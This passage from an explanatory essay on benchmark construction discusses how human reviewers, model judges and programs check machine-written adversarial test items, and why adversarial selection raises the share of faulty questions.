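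The evidence is limited because 20% of 35 problems is only seven, so a few faulty ones would matter. In the 65-problem comparison, the judge found about a tenth of Gemini 3 Flash's accepted problems invalid. GPT-5.4-mini's score also fell more than GPT-5.5's, from 95.7% to 59.3%, so the advantage of checkable tasks may still shrink as the tested model's lead grows.

### Who checks the machine-written items

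People still need to check the problems that language models write. The BenchEvolver team had people review all 90 new problems considered for its published benchmark, LiveCodeBench-Plus. It dropped those that reviewers rated below 3 out of 5 and those that models solved too often or almost never, which left 64. It then added 27 difficult original problems.

By dropping the problems that almost no model solved, the team may have thrown out some of its best questions, because scores alone don't show whether a problem is very hard or broken. Keeping them would have required reviewers who could solve them, and such people are scarcer than the crowdworkers who checked Adversarial NLI.

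Model judges are cheaper, but they miss errors. In one ArenaBencher example, GPT-4o rewrote a fantasy story question about distances and left out a time limit that the solver needed. The new question had no answer, but GPT-4o still approved it as the judge. The same model wrote and judged the item, although the paper calls the judge independent. A model that overlooks a missing fact when writing may well overlook it again when checking.

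Chen and colleagues compared their judge with people on a sample of items. The judge and the people agreed only 68% of the time on whether a question tested the intended ability. The judge approved about 79% of the final questions on this criterion, and if people had approved the same share at random, the two would still have agreed about 67% of the time. They agreed more often on the other criteria, at 85%.

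Adversarial selection increases the share of faulty questions that the judge missed, as it did with wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose 20% of the drafts are faulty, the judge catches 80% of those, and models fail all the faulty drafts that remain. If models also fail half the sound drafts, 9% of the finished test is faulty. If better models fail only 5% of the sound drafts, half the finished test is faulty, even though the writer and the judge are no worse than before.

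A program can replace the judge when it can work out the right answer. This is possible in much of programming and some mathematics. One MetaBench-Harness question, for instance, asks how many ways there are to place chips of two colours on a three-by-five board under certain rules. A computer can try all of the roughly 14 million ways to fill the board.

Tasks that involve using the web are harder to check. In *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model records every search and calculation while it builds a new question. A second model then repeats each step and compares the results. Two rounds of this process cut GPT-5 Mini's score on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, from 45.5% to 17.4%.

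One original GAIA question asks for the volume of a fish bag in a paper from the University of Leicester. The new version asks how many kilograms of fish a person can carry in containers made from five square metres of metal sheet, with a weight limit for each container. Repeating the steps shows that the recorded solution leads to the recorded answer, but a model still has to judge whether the question has other reasonable answers.

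No program can determine whether a text entails a statement, whether a remark is offensive or which everyday explanation makes the most sense, because the right answer depends on how people read the words. In Liu and colleagues' study, the annotators checked only the mathematics, so the claim that 91.4% of the new CommonsenseQA questions kept their original aim depends entirely on a model judge. Even where a program can prove an answer correct, it can't show that people would find the question easy, which an adversarial item also requires.
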